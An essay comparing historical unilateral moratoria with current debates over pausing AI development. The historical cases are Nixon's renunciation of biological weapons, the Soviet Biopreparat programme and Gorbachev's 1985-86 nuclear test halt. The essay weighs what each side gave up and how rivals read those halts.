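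An official Chinese reply to a later statement by Amodei was milder. On 8 December the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework to keep AI "safe, reliable and under control", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). In the quoted remarks, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. The change of tone need not mean that anyone in Beijing had changed their mind, since a nationalist tabloid and a foreign ministry have different roles.

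### What a state can spare

The second argument starts from a selection effect in the record of treaty compliance. Some scholars had concluded from the finding that states nearly always keep their treaties that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway, so the good record shows how carefully they choose. They proposed measuring the depth of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would otherwise have done.

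For a moratorium, this means comparing the halt with the state's earlier plans. Regardless of how it presents the decision, a government that had scheduled two tests gives up less by stopping than one that had scheduled twenty.

Suppose a government has a hundred military activities it could halt. Twenty have become almost worthless to it, and it halts fifteen of those. The other eighty are still valuable, and it halts five. Its rival sees twenty halts, of which fifteen, or 75%, involved almost worthless activities, even though most of the original hundred were valuable. Without other information, the rival should assume that the government gave up little in any particular halt. Historians face the same difficulty, because a moratorium that has lasted thirty years may show that restraint can endure, or only that nobody wanted to resume.

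President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is a good example. On 25 November 1969 he renounced their use, limited American research to defence and ordered the disposal of existing stocks. His administration saw little military need for them. Germs take days to work and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would never use germs, and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The United States also had something to gain, because biological weapons are cheap, and if they spread, poorer states could threaten a country they had no hope of matching in bombers and missiles.

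Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the capability, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could be effective over large areas. Officials in the same government often disagree like this about what it can spare, since armed services seldom admit that one of their programmes is useless. These disagreements help outsiders test the argument, because budgets, schedules and objections from before the announcement show what officials then thought they were losing.

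Without a test of this kind, the argument is circular. If the only evidence that a state gave up little is that it agreed to the halt, no halt could ever count as a sacrifice. Critics also have to allow for restraint that becomes a sacrifice only later. A new technology may make a weapon attractive after a state has given it up, and by then a treaty or foreign opinion may make the decision hard to reverse.

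Amodei's own description of the slowdown he proposed in September leaves it open to this criticism. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This is attractive as policy, but it closely resembles what Downs and colleagues thought states sign up to. In his second essay, Amodei answered the suspicion that Anthropic gives up nothing by being cautious. He said the company had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. An outsider would need to see what the company had planned before each decision to know how much it lost.

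A full halt would be harder to dismiss as cheap in late 2026 than a year or two earlier. In September Karpf described Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public after two consecutive profitable quarters, while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion or more a year in revenue. The share sale followed on 19 November. Competitors could now see from Anthropic's share price what a halt had cost it, though its shareholders are also a reason to expect that it won't stop.

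### Using the time to gain

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when Nixon made his announcement, and its leaders then greatly expanded it. They set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian organisation. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstruct its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme, which developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments began to grasp the size of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, twenty years after the American renunciation.

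Disbelief also played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their work better. The American government may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that a secret programme was still running. Nobody knows how much these reports influenced Soviet decisions, but if Garthoff is right, one part of the American government was undermining a signal that another part had sent.

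The renunciation also helped produce a treaty. In 1968 Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, while the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with both together. When Nixon gave up the American weapons, he also endorsed the aims of the British draft, which spared the United States the awkwardness of asking others to ban something it was still making. Moscow dropped its objection in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after the renunciation, and more than 180 states now belong to it. But it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built Biopreparat after signing it.

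The treaty supports Osgood's hope that one side's restraint will lead the other to reciprocate, while the secret programme supports those who say that a rival will exploit the concession. But the American halt may not have caused the Soviet expansion. Soviet biologists already had a reason to seek military money, because their country had fallen behind in genetics, and they might have obtained it whatever Nixon did. A continuing American programme would have given them another argument for funding.

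The United States also lost little by being deceived. Its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and the Soviet Union never used biological weapons against it. The deception would have been much more serious in a field where a lead of a year or two could decide the contest.

### The American lead in AI

Many American leaders think a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up. President Trump said on 14 September that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, The Straits Times reported. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, has also warned against losing ground to China. If they are right, the United States could permanently lose its lead through even a short halt that China does not match.

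Unlike Trump, Amodei wants a slowdown, but he agrees that it matters who builds powerful AI first. In November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports a 6 December post in which he expanded on the first reason, opposing any American pause that was not part of a global one including China. If a "truly global, verifiable pause" did include China, he wrote, "then yes, we should do it". He rated the chances as very low, particularly of sustaining such a pause for long, but added that "we should try".

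Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, presented this as support for a conditional pause. It reads differently from the November essay, which called pausing undesirable without making an exception, but it was not a new position for the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic said in June that a real pause would need major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify.

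Amodei thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. As AsiaOne describes it, advanced democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, and China would limit its own AI development because the technology threatens the Communist Party. Neither government would have to trust the other. China would give up only what its leaders already have reason to fear, so Amodei is in effect relying on the argument that states restrain themselves when it suits them. But this depends on the party fearing AI more than it fears falling behind, and export controls give it more reason to fear falling behind.

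Amodei's critics attack different parts of his argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The case against a pause rests heavily on this assertion, because being first is much less valuable if nobody can make the technology safe in the time an American lead provides. Lifland's objection concerns the odds of an agreement with China, which Amodei estimates are "very low" and which Lifland's early pause is meant to improve. If Washington will not pause until Beijing agrees, and Beijing sees no sign that Washington is serious, the two are stuck in the waiting game Osgood described.

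In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had arranged with China during a state visit in September. Two governments can evidently set up such a channel without either one pausing AI development first, though a hotline is a much smaller commitment than a pause.

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* argues against a position that applies to companies and their employees as well as governments. In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, the position holds that companies that take the dangers of AI seriously must stop regardless of what their competitors do, and that their employees should resign, including those who work on safety. It also holds that a country that takes the dangers seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China races on. Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will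 happen. He wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the most careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe.

His central claim, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that many actions that improve the chances of Plan A reduce the chances of surviving if Plan A fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of being adopted and a 90% chance of working if it is, and that Plan C has a 60% chance of working if Plan A is not adopted. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 63%, with 9% from Plan A and 54% from Plan C. Now suppose that a campaign to stop unilaterally raises the chance of adopting Plan A to 15%, but drives careful people out of the companies and cuts Plan C's chance of working to 50%. The total falls to 56%. The campaign would improve the overall chance only if Plan C's chance of working stayed above about 58%.

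The answer changes if Plan C's chance is 10% to begin with, instead of 60%. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 18%, and it stays at about 18% if the campaign again raises Plan A to 15% but halves Plan C's chance to 5%. Much of the dispute over stopping first therefore comes from a disagreement about alignment, because people who think careful companies would probably succeed see much more to lose than people who think they would probably fail.

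Mowshowitz calls the low odds of a global pause Alexander's strongest point, but denies that the trade-off holds for every action. He also thinks that the world as a whole should pursue Plan A and prepare for Plan C, but that not every person or group has to do both.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a pause by the leaders might make the fallback more dangerous. Monitoring a model closely during training costs money, and delaying it when something looks wrong takes time. A company can do both only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, those behind would catch up, and all of them would then have to take more risks to compete. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so on this view a pause now would use up the lead too early. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the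 sponsorship did not affect the views in it.

But a company can save its lead for a later pause only if it has one. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead when it wants to stop and work on safety. If so, Alexander and Decker are still right that a company that paused today would soon lose first place, but the later pause they want to protect would last only a few weeks, so racing to preserve it would gain little.

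In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin objects to the reasoning behind Plan C, using an older distinction of Alexander's. Asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right, while symmetric ones, such as violence, work equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks both sides in a conflict often have good grounds to believe they are right. Racing to develop a dangerous technology in order to handle it responsibly is then a symmetric weapon, because a laboratory in China could adopt the same plan for the same reasons. The result would be the race that both were worried about.

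Alexander replied that he also favours bargaining. His first choice, as quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, is a mutual pause by everyone, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies negotiate among themselves. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. His position is closer to Irving's than the title of his post suggests, since Irving's company would also resume training if nobody followed. They still disagree about whether one company should stop before the others have promised anything.

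China would gain less from an American halt if its laboratories learn from American models, as the complaints about distillation imply, because they would eventually have nothing new to copy. Suppose, again for illustration, that China is six months behind and owes half its speed to copying. If the United States stopped, China would draw level after six months and then continue at half speed, so after a year it would be three months ahead instead of six. Critics could reasonably answer that three months might be enough if AI systems were by then doing most of the work of improving themselves.

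### Points that evidence can decide

Past moratoria can't show whether superintelligent AI can be made safe or how bad it would be for China to build it first, but they can help with narrower questions.

1. **Was the restraint costly?** Test schedules, budgets and objections from before the halt show what the state expected to lose. If it had just finished a modernisation cycle, the critics' argument about spare weapons gains strength.

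2. **Did the rival believe it?** Private records are better evidence here than speeches, because a government may ridicule a halt in public while its own analysts take it seriously. They may also show whether officials weighed the halt at all before dismissing it.

3. **Does an unanswered halt achieve anything?** The rival may carry on while the halt affects its legislature, its allies or a later negotiation. The difficulty is to show that these changes would not have come anyway.

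4. **Does restraint last when nobody inspects it?** Biopreparat shows that a state can break even a signed treaty on a huge scale for many years. A single case cannot show how often this happens, or whether it happens as readily with activities that are harder to hide than germs.

5. **Does AI resemble these cases?** The comparison is weaker if a rival can train models in secret, if a few months' lead is decisive, or if private companies can carry on after a government has promised to stop.

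## The Soviet test moratorium: its cost and how Washington read it

Gorbachev first raised a halt to nuclear testing with Reagan privately, seven weeks before he announced one publicly. Both governments have since declassified letters, memoranda and directives from the period that show much about what Moscow gave up and what officials in Washington thought the Soviets were doing.

### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

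Newspapers were reporting on a possible Soviet test moratorium by the spring of 1985. In April the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a reply to the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, about a halt starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, Moscow told the group that the halt "could" begin if the other nuclear powers accepted it, while the Soviet news agency TASS seemed to promise one regardless of what they did. Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral and the group's deputy director, called the wording "troublesome".

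Gorbachev's letter to Reagan of 10 June was mostly about space weapons, regional conflicts and general complaints about American policy. In a single paragraph on testing, he suggested bringing into force two treaties from 1974 and 1976 that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, reopening talks with Britain on a complete ban, and persuading all the nuclear powers to adopt a moratorium "as soon as possible". George Shultz wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new.

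Gorbachev's letter of 28 July dealt only with the halt, which was due to end on 1 January 1986 unless the United States joined. TASS and Soviet television announced the halt the next day.

The United States did not stop testing, but Gorbachev kept extending the Soviet halt. In January 1986 he renewed it for three months as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. In March he offered to continue past the new deadline for as long as the United States did not test, and called for a special summit on a joint moratorium. The Americans tested on 10 April, and the next day Moscow declared itself free to resume, but it did not test. Two weeks later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and on 14 May, in a television address about the disaster, Gorbachev extended the halt to 6 August. On 18 August he extended it again, to 1 January 1987.

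The United States continued testing on its own schedule. On 27 September 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, handed Reagan a letter in which Gorbachev again asked him to join the moratorium. Three days later Reagan approved the next fiscal year's tests in a White House directive, *The FY 1986 CHARIOTEER Nuclear Test Program* (1985).

By the end of 1986 senior Soviet officials wanted to resume testing. On 8 December five of them, including Dobrynin and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, sent the party leadership a secret paper, which the Wilson Center has published in translation as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986). They wrote that the halt had had great political importance, but that the Americans had carried out 23 tests during it and that abstaining any longer "might cause harm to our security". They proposed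 that the Soviet Union wait for the first American test of 1987 before resuming, and stand ready to stop again whenever Washington did. They also suggested announcing this near the end of a week, when Western media covered world events most fully.

The Soviet government announced the decision on 18 December, and in January Gorbachev sent a message about the moratorium to the UN secretary-general. The first American test came on 3 February 1987 (Owens 1987, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*), and the first Soviet test followed about three weeks later.

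### What Moscow gave up

The yearly totals of nuclear explosions are the simplest measure of what the Soviet Union gave up. The totals below, from the Arms Control Association's tally, include Soviet explosions for civil purposes, such as surveying the rock beneath Siberia, because the moratorium stopped those too.

| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19 | 18 |
| 1983 | 25 | 18 |
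| 1984 | 27 | 18 |
| 1985 | 10 | 17 |
| 1986 | 0 | 14 |
| 1987 | 23 | 14 |
| 1988 | 16 | 15 |
| 1989 | 7 | 11 |

From 1982 to 1984 the Soviet Union averaged about 24 nuclear explosions a year. At that pace it would have carried out about 37 in the 19 months of the moratorium. Some of these would have been for civil purposes, so the military lost fewer tests than that.

Reagan denied that the Soviet Union lost anything by stopping its tests. He told reporters in August 1985, in remarks that Bidgood and Revill quote, that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do", so a joint halt would have kept the United States from catching up. The State Department and Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, were more cautious. In a reply to Gorbachev that they drafted that month, now in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* (1985) folder,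 they accused Moscow only of speeding up and completing its "essential testing for 1985". The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a conservative critique of a proposal in Congress, also limited the charge to that year's programme.

The difference matters because a country that has finished only its tests for the year gives up little by stopping in August but more with each month of the following year, while one that has finished testing altogether could stop for ever without giving up anything. Reagan's version doesn't fit what happened in 1987. The Soviet Union carried out 23 explosions in about ten months, so it evidently had plenty of testing left to do.

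The staff's version is harder to judge, because yearly totals don't show whether tests were bunched together just before the halt, as American officials said they were. All ten Soviet explosions of 1985 came before August, a rate of about 17 a year. That is slower than in either of the two years before and doesn't look like a rush to finish, but there could still have been few tests in the spring and many in July. Moscow had also been talking since April about stopping on 6 August, which gave its weapons designers time to bring forward the most urgent experiments. The first five months of the moratorium may well have delayed Soviet weapons work very little.

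The state of Soviet weapons development also suggests that the moratorium set Moscow back only modestly. The Soviet Union had begun modernising its strategic forces in the late 1970s, and by 1985 the work had slowed. Bidgood and Revill cite the analyst Pavel Podvig's finding that Moscow started only one new strategic programme in the 1980s, the R-36M2, a heavy missile that NATO called the SS-18. Its flight tests began in March 1986, during the moratorium, because they didn't require a nuclear explosion. In the United States, Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber in 1981 and announced plans to deploy the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. Much of that work was still going on, so missing the same number of tests would probably have hurt the Americans more.

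Even so, people in Moscow complained. The US Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media, collected their remarks in an analysis of 20 August 1986, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* (1986) folder. General Nikolai Chervov, who spoke for the General Staff on arms control, said on Budapest radio that a side that renounces tests "falls significantly behind" while the other keeps learning, and that its military and economic interests both suffer. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, told a Prague newspaper that the halt was a "risky step" that weakened Soviet defence to some extent. Aleksandr Bovin, a commentator for the newspaper Izvestiya, told Soviet television viewers that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it".

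Gorbachev also had to defend the policy at home. In his August 1986 address he acknowledged "justified" alarm in letters from Soviet citizens about the risk of stopping tests while the Americans continued, and he assured them that the leadership knew whom it was dealing with. He had given similar assurances in March. The day after the August speech, the party's Central Committee called in top officials from the media and public organisations and gave them propaganda tasks connected with the extension. Because the leaders present worked mainly on domestic affairs, the American analysts inferred that the campaign was aimed at Soviet citizens and that the decision may have been controversial.

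Public complaints alone are weak evidence. A government that wanted the world to admire its sacrifice would have reason to let a general describe how much it hurt, and Chervov and Zagladin each either added that the halt was worth it politically or spoke to foreign audiences. The secret paper of December 1986 is better evidence because it was written for colleagues who would decide whether to resume testing. It also warned of damage to Soviet security from a longer halt, but it said only that this "might" happen, and it didn't name a weapon that the halt had delayed. Sokolov, as defence minister, also had an interest in making the danger sound serious.

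The plans for 1987 are some evidence of how badly the military needed the lost tests. The proposal was to hold the number of explosions to roughly the level before the moratorium, to keep the goodwill it had earned. The total of 23 was close to the earlier average, so Moscow didn't make up the 37 or so explosions it had missed, as it might have done if whole weapons programmes had been waiting for them. In December the New Zealand newspaper the Press also reported concern in the Soviet armed forces about military setbacks, again without an example (*Soviet N-tests to resume*, 1986).

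The halt probably did the Soviet Union little harm in 1985 and moderate harm in 1986, and it never came close to endangering a country that had, by later estimates, about 40,000 nuclear warheads. Soviet weapons designers lost a year and a half of experiments while their competitors carried out more than twenty, and Gorbachev used up some of his authority at home by asking the military to accept this. By Osgood's standard, the halt was a reasonable opening step because it required some sacrifice but left the Soviet ability to retaliate intact. Whether the sacrifice was large enough to convince a suspicious rival depended on how carefully that rival measured Soviet losses.

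### A private letter and a public announcement

American officials objected first to how Gorbachev had made the offer. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, received the private letter only about a day before the announcement appeared in the newspapers. Bidgood and Revill found the phrase "grandstand call" in the American records. Matlock later explained that the Soviet Union typically published an offer at the same time as it was delivered "when no agreement is expected". In the August draft reply, Reagan told Gorbachev that he had learned of the immediate announcement "with regret and some surprise", and that it seemed better suited to propaganda than to negotiation.

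It is hard to believe that the moratorium surprised the White House, which knew it was coming and had time to prepare. When the State Department forwarded Gorbachev's letter, its executive secretary, Nicholas Platt, wrote in an attached note that a Soviet moratorium starting on the Hiroshima anniversary "had been widely expected" and that Gorbachev planned to announce it publicly. The note is in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)* (1985) folder.

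Washington used the time to get its own offer out first. Reagan had proposed at the United Nations in September 1984 that Soviet and American experts visit each other's test sites. By 18 July 1985, the State Department was already preparing to invite Soviet experts to Nevada, according to Matlock's *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (1985). The idea of a visit was therefore not a response to the moratorium, but once officials had Gorbachev's letter, they hurried to release the invitation "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", a phrase from the American files that Bidgood and Revill quote. Reagan made the offer privately in a letter to Gorbachev dated 27 July, and a White House spokesman repeated it to reporters on the 29th, shortly before the Soviet announcement.

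Each government sent a private letter, published its contents almost immediately and took the other's publicity as proof of bad faith. TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction from America's reluctance to limit testing. Gorbachev was calmer but no more welcoming in the September letter that Shevardnadze delivered. He wrote that continuing to test "albeit in the presence of somebody's observers" would be "the same arms race".

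He had a point, because the visit and the moratorium dealt with different problems. Under the American plan, Soviet experts would bring their own instruments to Nevada and measure the size, or yield, of a single explosion. In their own technical work, American officials favoured placing instruments within a few metres of the bomb to record its shock wave. Such measurements would help to show whether a country was keeping below the 150-kiloton limit, which Washington believed Moscow had probably exceeded. They would do very little to show whether a country had stopped testing, which requires detecting small explosions at sites that foreign experts have not been invited to visit. The Americans wanted better measurement before any wider limit, but the Soviet side saw the visit as a way to make continued American testing look more acceptable.

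The American offer had substance, because inviting Soviet scientists to one of its tests without asking for a visit in return meant giving up some secrecy. The invitation was itself a small unilateral initiative, and Moscow received it roughly as Washington received the moratorium.

### Khrushchev's moratorium and Star Wars

The complaint about manners drew on the memory of an earlier moratorium. In March 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a unilateral halt, just after the Soviet Union had finished a large series of tests and just before the United States was due to begin one. The United States and Britain went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. Talks on a test ban then opened in Geneva, and by early November all three countries had stopped testing, without signing anything or agreeing on inspection.

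This informal halt lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. It set off more than fifty explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at around 50 megatons. A series on that scale must have taken months to prepare, and the Americans had nothing comparable ready. President Kennedy said the following March that his country had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Matlock recalled that many in Reagan's administration were just as determined "never to be taken in again".

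They forgot that President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. Khrushchev therefore broke a halt to which neither side was firmly committed. Even so, the Soviets had prepared in secret, and the lesson that a country can get ready to test while it appears to be observing a halt was sound.

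But 1961 had shown the risk of joining a moratorium. American laboratories had slowed down because their own government had stopped testing, and the Soviet series caught them unprepared. In 1985 the United States was still testing, so a sudden Soviet return to testing would not have set it back. The memory of 1961 was a good reason to refuse a joint halt without inspection, but a weaker reason to think the Soviet halt was insincere. The longer Gorbachev went without testing, the less his conduct resembled Khrushchev's in 1958, when the Soviet Union resumed testing within about six months.

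Many officials also thought Gorbachev wanted to freeze the United States in the middle of its modernisation, while Soviet forces were newer. On 5 August Reagan said that his country would join a permanent ban, but only after it could match Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. An aide quickly explained that the president was proposing nothing new. The next week Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council staff argued in a memorandum summarising American policy that Soviet moratoria "impact asymmetrically and adversely" on American nuclear forces. The memorandum is now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985) folder.

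The suspicion extended to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Reagan's programme to develop a shield against missiles. One of its projects was a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which scientists could develop only by testing. Reagan wrote in his diary in September 1985 that he would not trade the programme away for Soviet cuts. He therefore would not accept a moratorium that damaged it, however sincerely Gorbachev meant it.

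The officials who suspected this were at least partly right. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper prepared for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, which noted that limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space-based weapons. The paper was written more than a year after the moratorium began, so it can't prove why Gorbachev started it, but it does show that Soviet planners saw the advantage.

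Gorbachev could have wanted to end the arms race and also have preferred to end it before the Americans put lasers in orbit, so an advantage of this kind doesn't make the halt a trick. The narrowest version of the American theory, that he cared only about freezing American programmes, is unlikely. Reagan refused within days of the offer in the summer of 1985. A leader with no other purpose would then have let the halt lapse on 1 January 1986 and resumed testing, but Gorbachev kept it going for another year.

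It is much weaker evidence against the theory that the halt was propaganda. Every extension brought favourable headlines whether or not the United States joined, and every American test sharpened the contrast. A leader who wanted headlines and one who wanted disarmament would both have carried on until the military disadvantage became too great. The December paper discusses Western broadcasting schedules, and its signatories seem to have been weighing publicity against that disadvantage. They also offered to stop testing again if Washington did, but the offer could have won headlines even if they didn't mean it.

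### A policy older than the offer

The United States had decided to keep testing three years before Gorbachev asked it to join his moratorium. In August 1982 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 51, a formal presidential order on security policy. It called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent", because the United States had to keep its warheads reliable and its designers in practice. A complete test ban remained a long-term objective, to be pursued after deep cuts in weapons, better verification and a reduced need for nuclear deterrence. Reagan added that a ban might favour the Soviets even if they complied fully.

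Better evidence of compliance may win over an official who thinks the rival will cheat, but not one who thinks the United States would be worse off even if both sides honestly stopped testing.

Gorbachev tried again in another letter on 5 December 1985. The White House replied on 19 December with a public statement, held by the Reagan Library (1985). It noted that Moscow had pressed its proposal "both publicly and through confidential diplomatic channels" and pointed again to the invitation to Nevada. On 23 December Reagan settled the matter in another directive, NSDD 203, issued as the White House's *Nuclear Testing Limitation* (1985). He decided that the 1982 policy remained valid and that, for as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests".

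By October 1986 the Soviet Union had gone more than fourteen months without a test, but the order of American priorities had not changed. In NSDD 247, the White House's *Ratification of Existing Treaties Limiting Nuclear Testing* (1986), Reagan wrote that verification of the two old treaties "has been and remains" his highest priority on testing. He was prepared to move forward on ratifying them once Moscow agreed to better measurement.

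### Americans who wanted to test the offer

Some officials thought Washington could do more than say no. Platt, forwarding the August draft reply, suggested that it might move the discussion "in a more positive direction". The draft had Reagan propose that each leader name a representative to meet privately and look for ways around the dispute over verification. In a less generous covering memorandum, McFarlane allowed that the Soviet leaders might be genuinely interested, and added that a refusal even to talk would strengthen America's public position. Matlock kept the letter ready in case McFarlane's soundings favoured it, but the file contains no sign that Reagan sent it.

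Shultz was willing to go further, at least in a draft letter to Shevardnadze, which is in the same Reagan Library folder as Kraemer's summary. He wrote that the two countries' recent initiatives had created momentum on testing that it would be sensible to use. He proposed that technical experts visit both countries' test sites after the leaders met in Geneva that November. If the experts found a reliable way to measure explosions, the administration would ask the Senate to approve the two treaties and would join Moscow in announcing talks on a lower limit. This was still far from a moratorium, but unlike the Nevada invitation by itself, it offered Gorbachev something in return for inspection.

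Kraemer and his colleague Robert Linhard warned McFarlane that few arms control questions had divided the administration as bitterly as the one these drafts raised, and wrote of "bloody battles" over earlier studies and directives. The president would have had to reopen those disputes to offer Gorbachev a new response.

Both sides seemed to shift around the end of 1985. Gorbachev had hinted that he might allow inspectors onto Soviet test sites, which Moscow had resisted for decades. Time magazine reported that the hint had led Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a test ban, and that he had sent a letter which aides called conciliatory. In mid-December 46 senators, twelve of them Republicans, had also written to Reagan. But Reagan's letter proposed that experts discuss verification, and it went out at about the time he signed NSDD 203. It was probably the reply that the directive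 had called for, in which case Reagan had softened his tone without changing his policy.

Reagan could respond warmly to a Soviet proposal when it matched something he wanted. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) traces the argument caused by Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which reached Reagan that month. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda" and said it was meant to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, agreed about its purpose. Reagan refused to dismiss it, writing in his diary that some "wanted to tag it as publicity stunt" and that he "said no".

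Reagan reacted differently to the moratorium. The abolition plan did not require Moscow to give up anything when Gorbachev announced it, and some of the Soviet officers who drafted it expected the Americans to refuse. The moratorium had already stopped Soviet testing for five months. If Reagan had judged proposals by what the other side gave up, he would have taken the moratorium more seriously. But he had dreamed for years of abolishing nuclear weapons, and he had no comparable wish to stop testing them while they existed. Gorbachev, who knew little of this debate, complained to visiting members of Congress in April that Washington treated his proposals as propaganda. He asked why it did not "catch Gorbachev at his word" and accept one.

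### Would a costlier or quieter halt have worked?

The political scientist Alan Collins gives the most favourable reading of Gorbachev's persistence. In *GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War* (1998) he interprets Soviet policy through Osgood's strategy, and the moratorium fits much of it. Gorbachev announced the step beforehand, carried it out on time, invited a response and continued for a long time without one. When he ended the moratorium, he waited for an American test before resuming and planned to test no faster than before. Collins concludes, in a passage that Bidgood and Revill quote, that Moscow's willingness to persist "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust".

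The moratorium plausibly improved the Soviet image among Western publics and some allied governments, but the evidence that it did so in the White House is thin up to the end of 1986. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), also thought the initiative had improved the Soviet image, but they credited it with persuading only "a few" of Reagan's officials. Gorbachev also departed from Osgood's advice to vary the gestures, which may have mattered because each extension of the moratorium repeated the last and Washington could give the same answer every time.

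A halt that involved more sacrifice would have resolved some of the doubts. If Gorbachev had stopped in January, before that year's tests, nobody could have said he had already finished them. He could have promised two years instead of five months, or had engineers destroy the tunnels at the main test site in Kazakhstan, so that resuming would take years. Inviting foreigners to watch the idle site would have been a smaller sacrifice, and would have directly addressed the distrust left by 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Gorbachev did let American scientists set up seismometers near the site in the summer of 1986, by private arrangement.

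None of this would have removed the larger obstacle, which was that under its 1982 policy the United States expected to gain nothing from a mutual halt in the near future, and perhaps to lose by it. When the gain from mutual restraint, G, is zero, the threshold of belief for joining a halt, L / (G + L), rises to 100%. Even if Gorbachev had destroyed all the test tunnels in Kazakhstan and convinced Washington of his good faith, the United States would still have gone on testing to maintain and improve its weapons.

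So American officials might have believed Gorbachev and still refused to stop testing. This is easy to miss because those who had decided to keep testing for their own reasons found it convenient to call the Soviet offer insincere. They were more comfortable telling reporters that the offer was propaganda than saying they wanted to finish their own warheads.

A better announcement would probably have changed even less. If Gorbachev had waited a month between his private letter and the public one, Matlock could not have called it typical Soviet procedure, and the two governments might have talked. But Gorbachev did press the proposal confidentially that autumn, as the White House acknowledged, and he received the same answer. He had also raised a moratorium privately in June, when Shultz saw nothing new in it. A private offer that combined the halt with inspection from the start might have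 helped, since Shultz and Matlock both wanted to explore that combination. In August 1986 Matlock still judged Soviet sincerity by verification, writing in *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* (Matlock, 1986) that if the Soviet Union was interested in ending tests, "it will work with us to improve verification procedures".

The same month, the broadcast analysts' report on Soviet military unease went into Matlock's files. It contained some of the best evidence Washington then had that the halt was hurting the Soviet side. In his note, Matlock did not estimate what the Soviet Union had lost by not testing for a year. He judged Moscow by its conduct on verification and its war in Afghanistan. The report, now in the Reagan Library, may have arrived too late to affect the note, or he may have thought that complaints from a few generals proved little.

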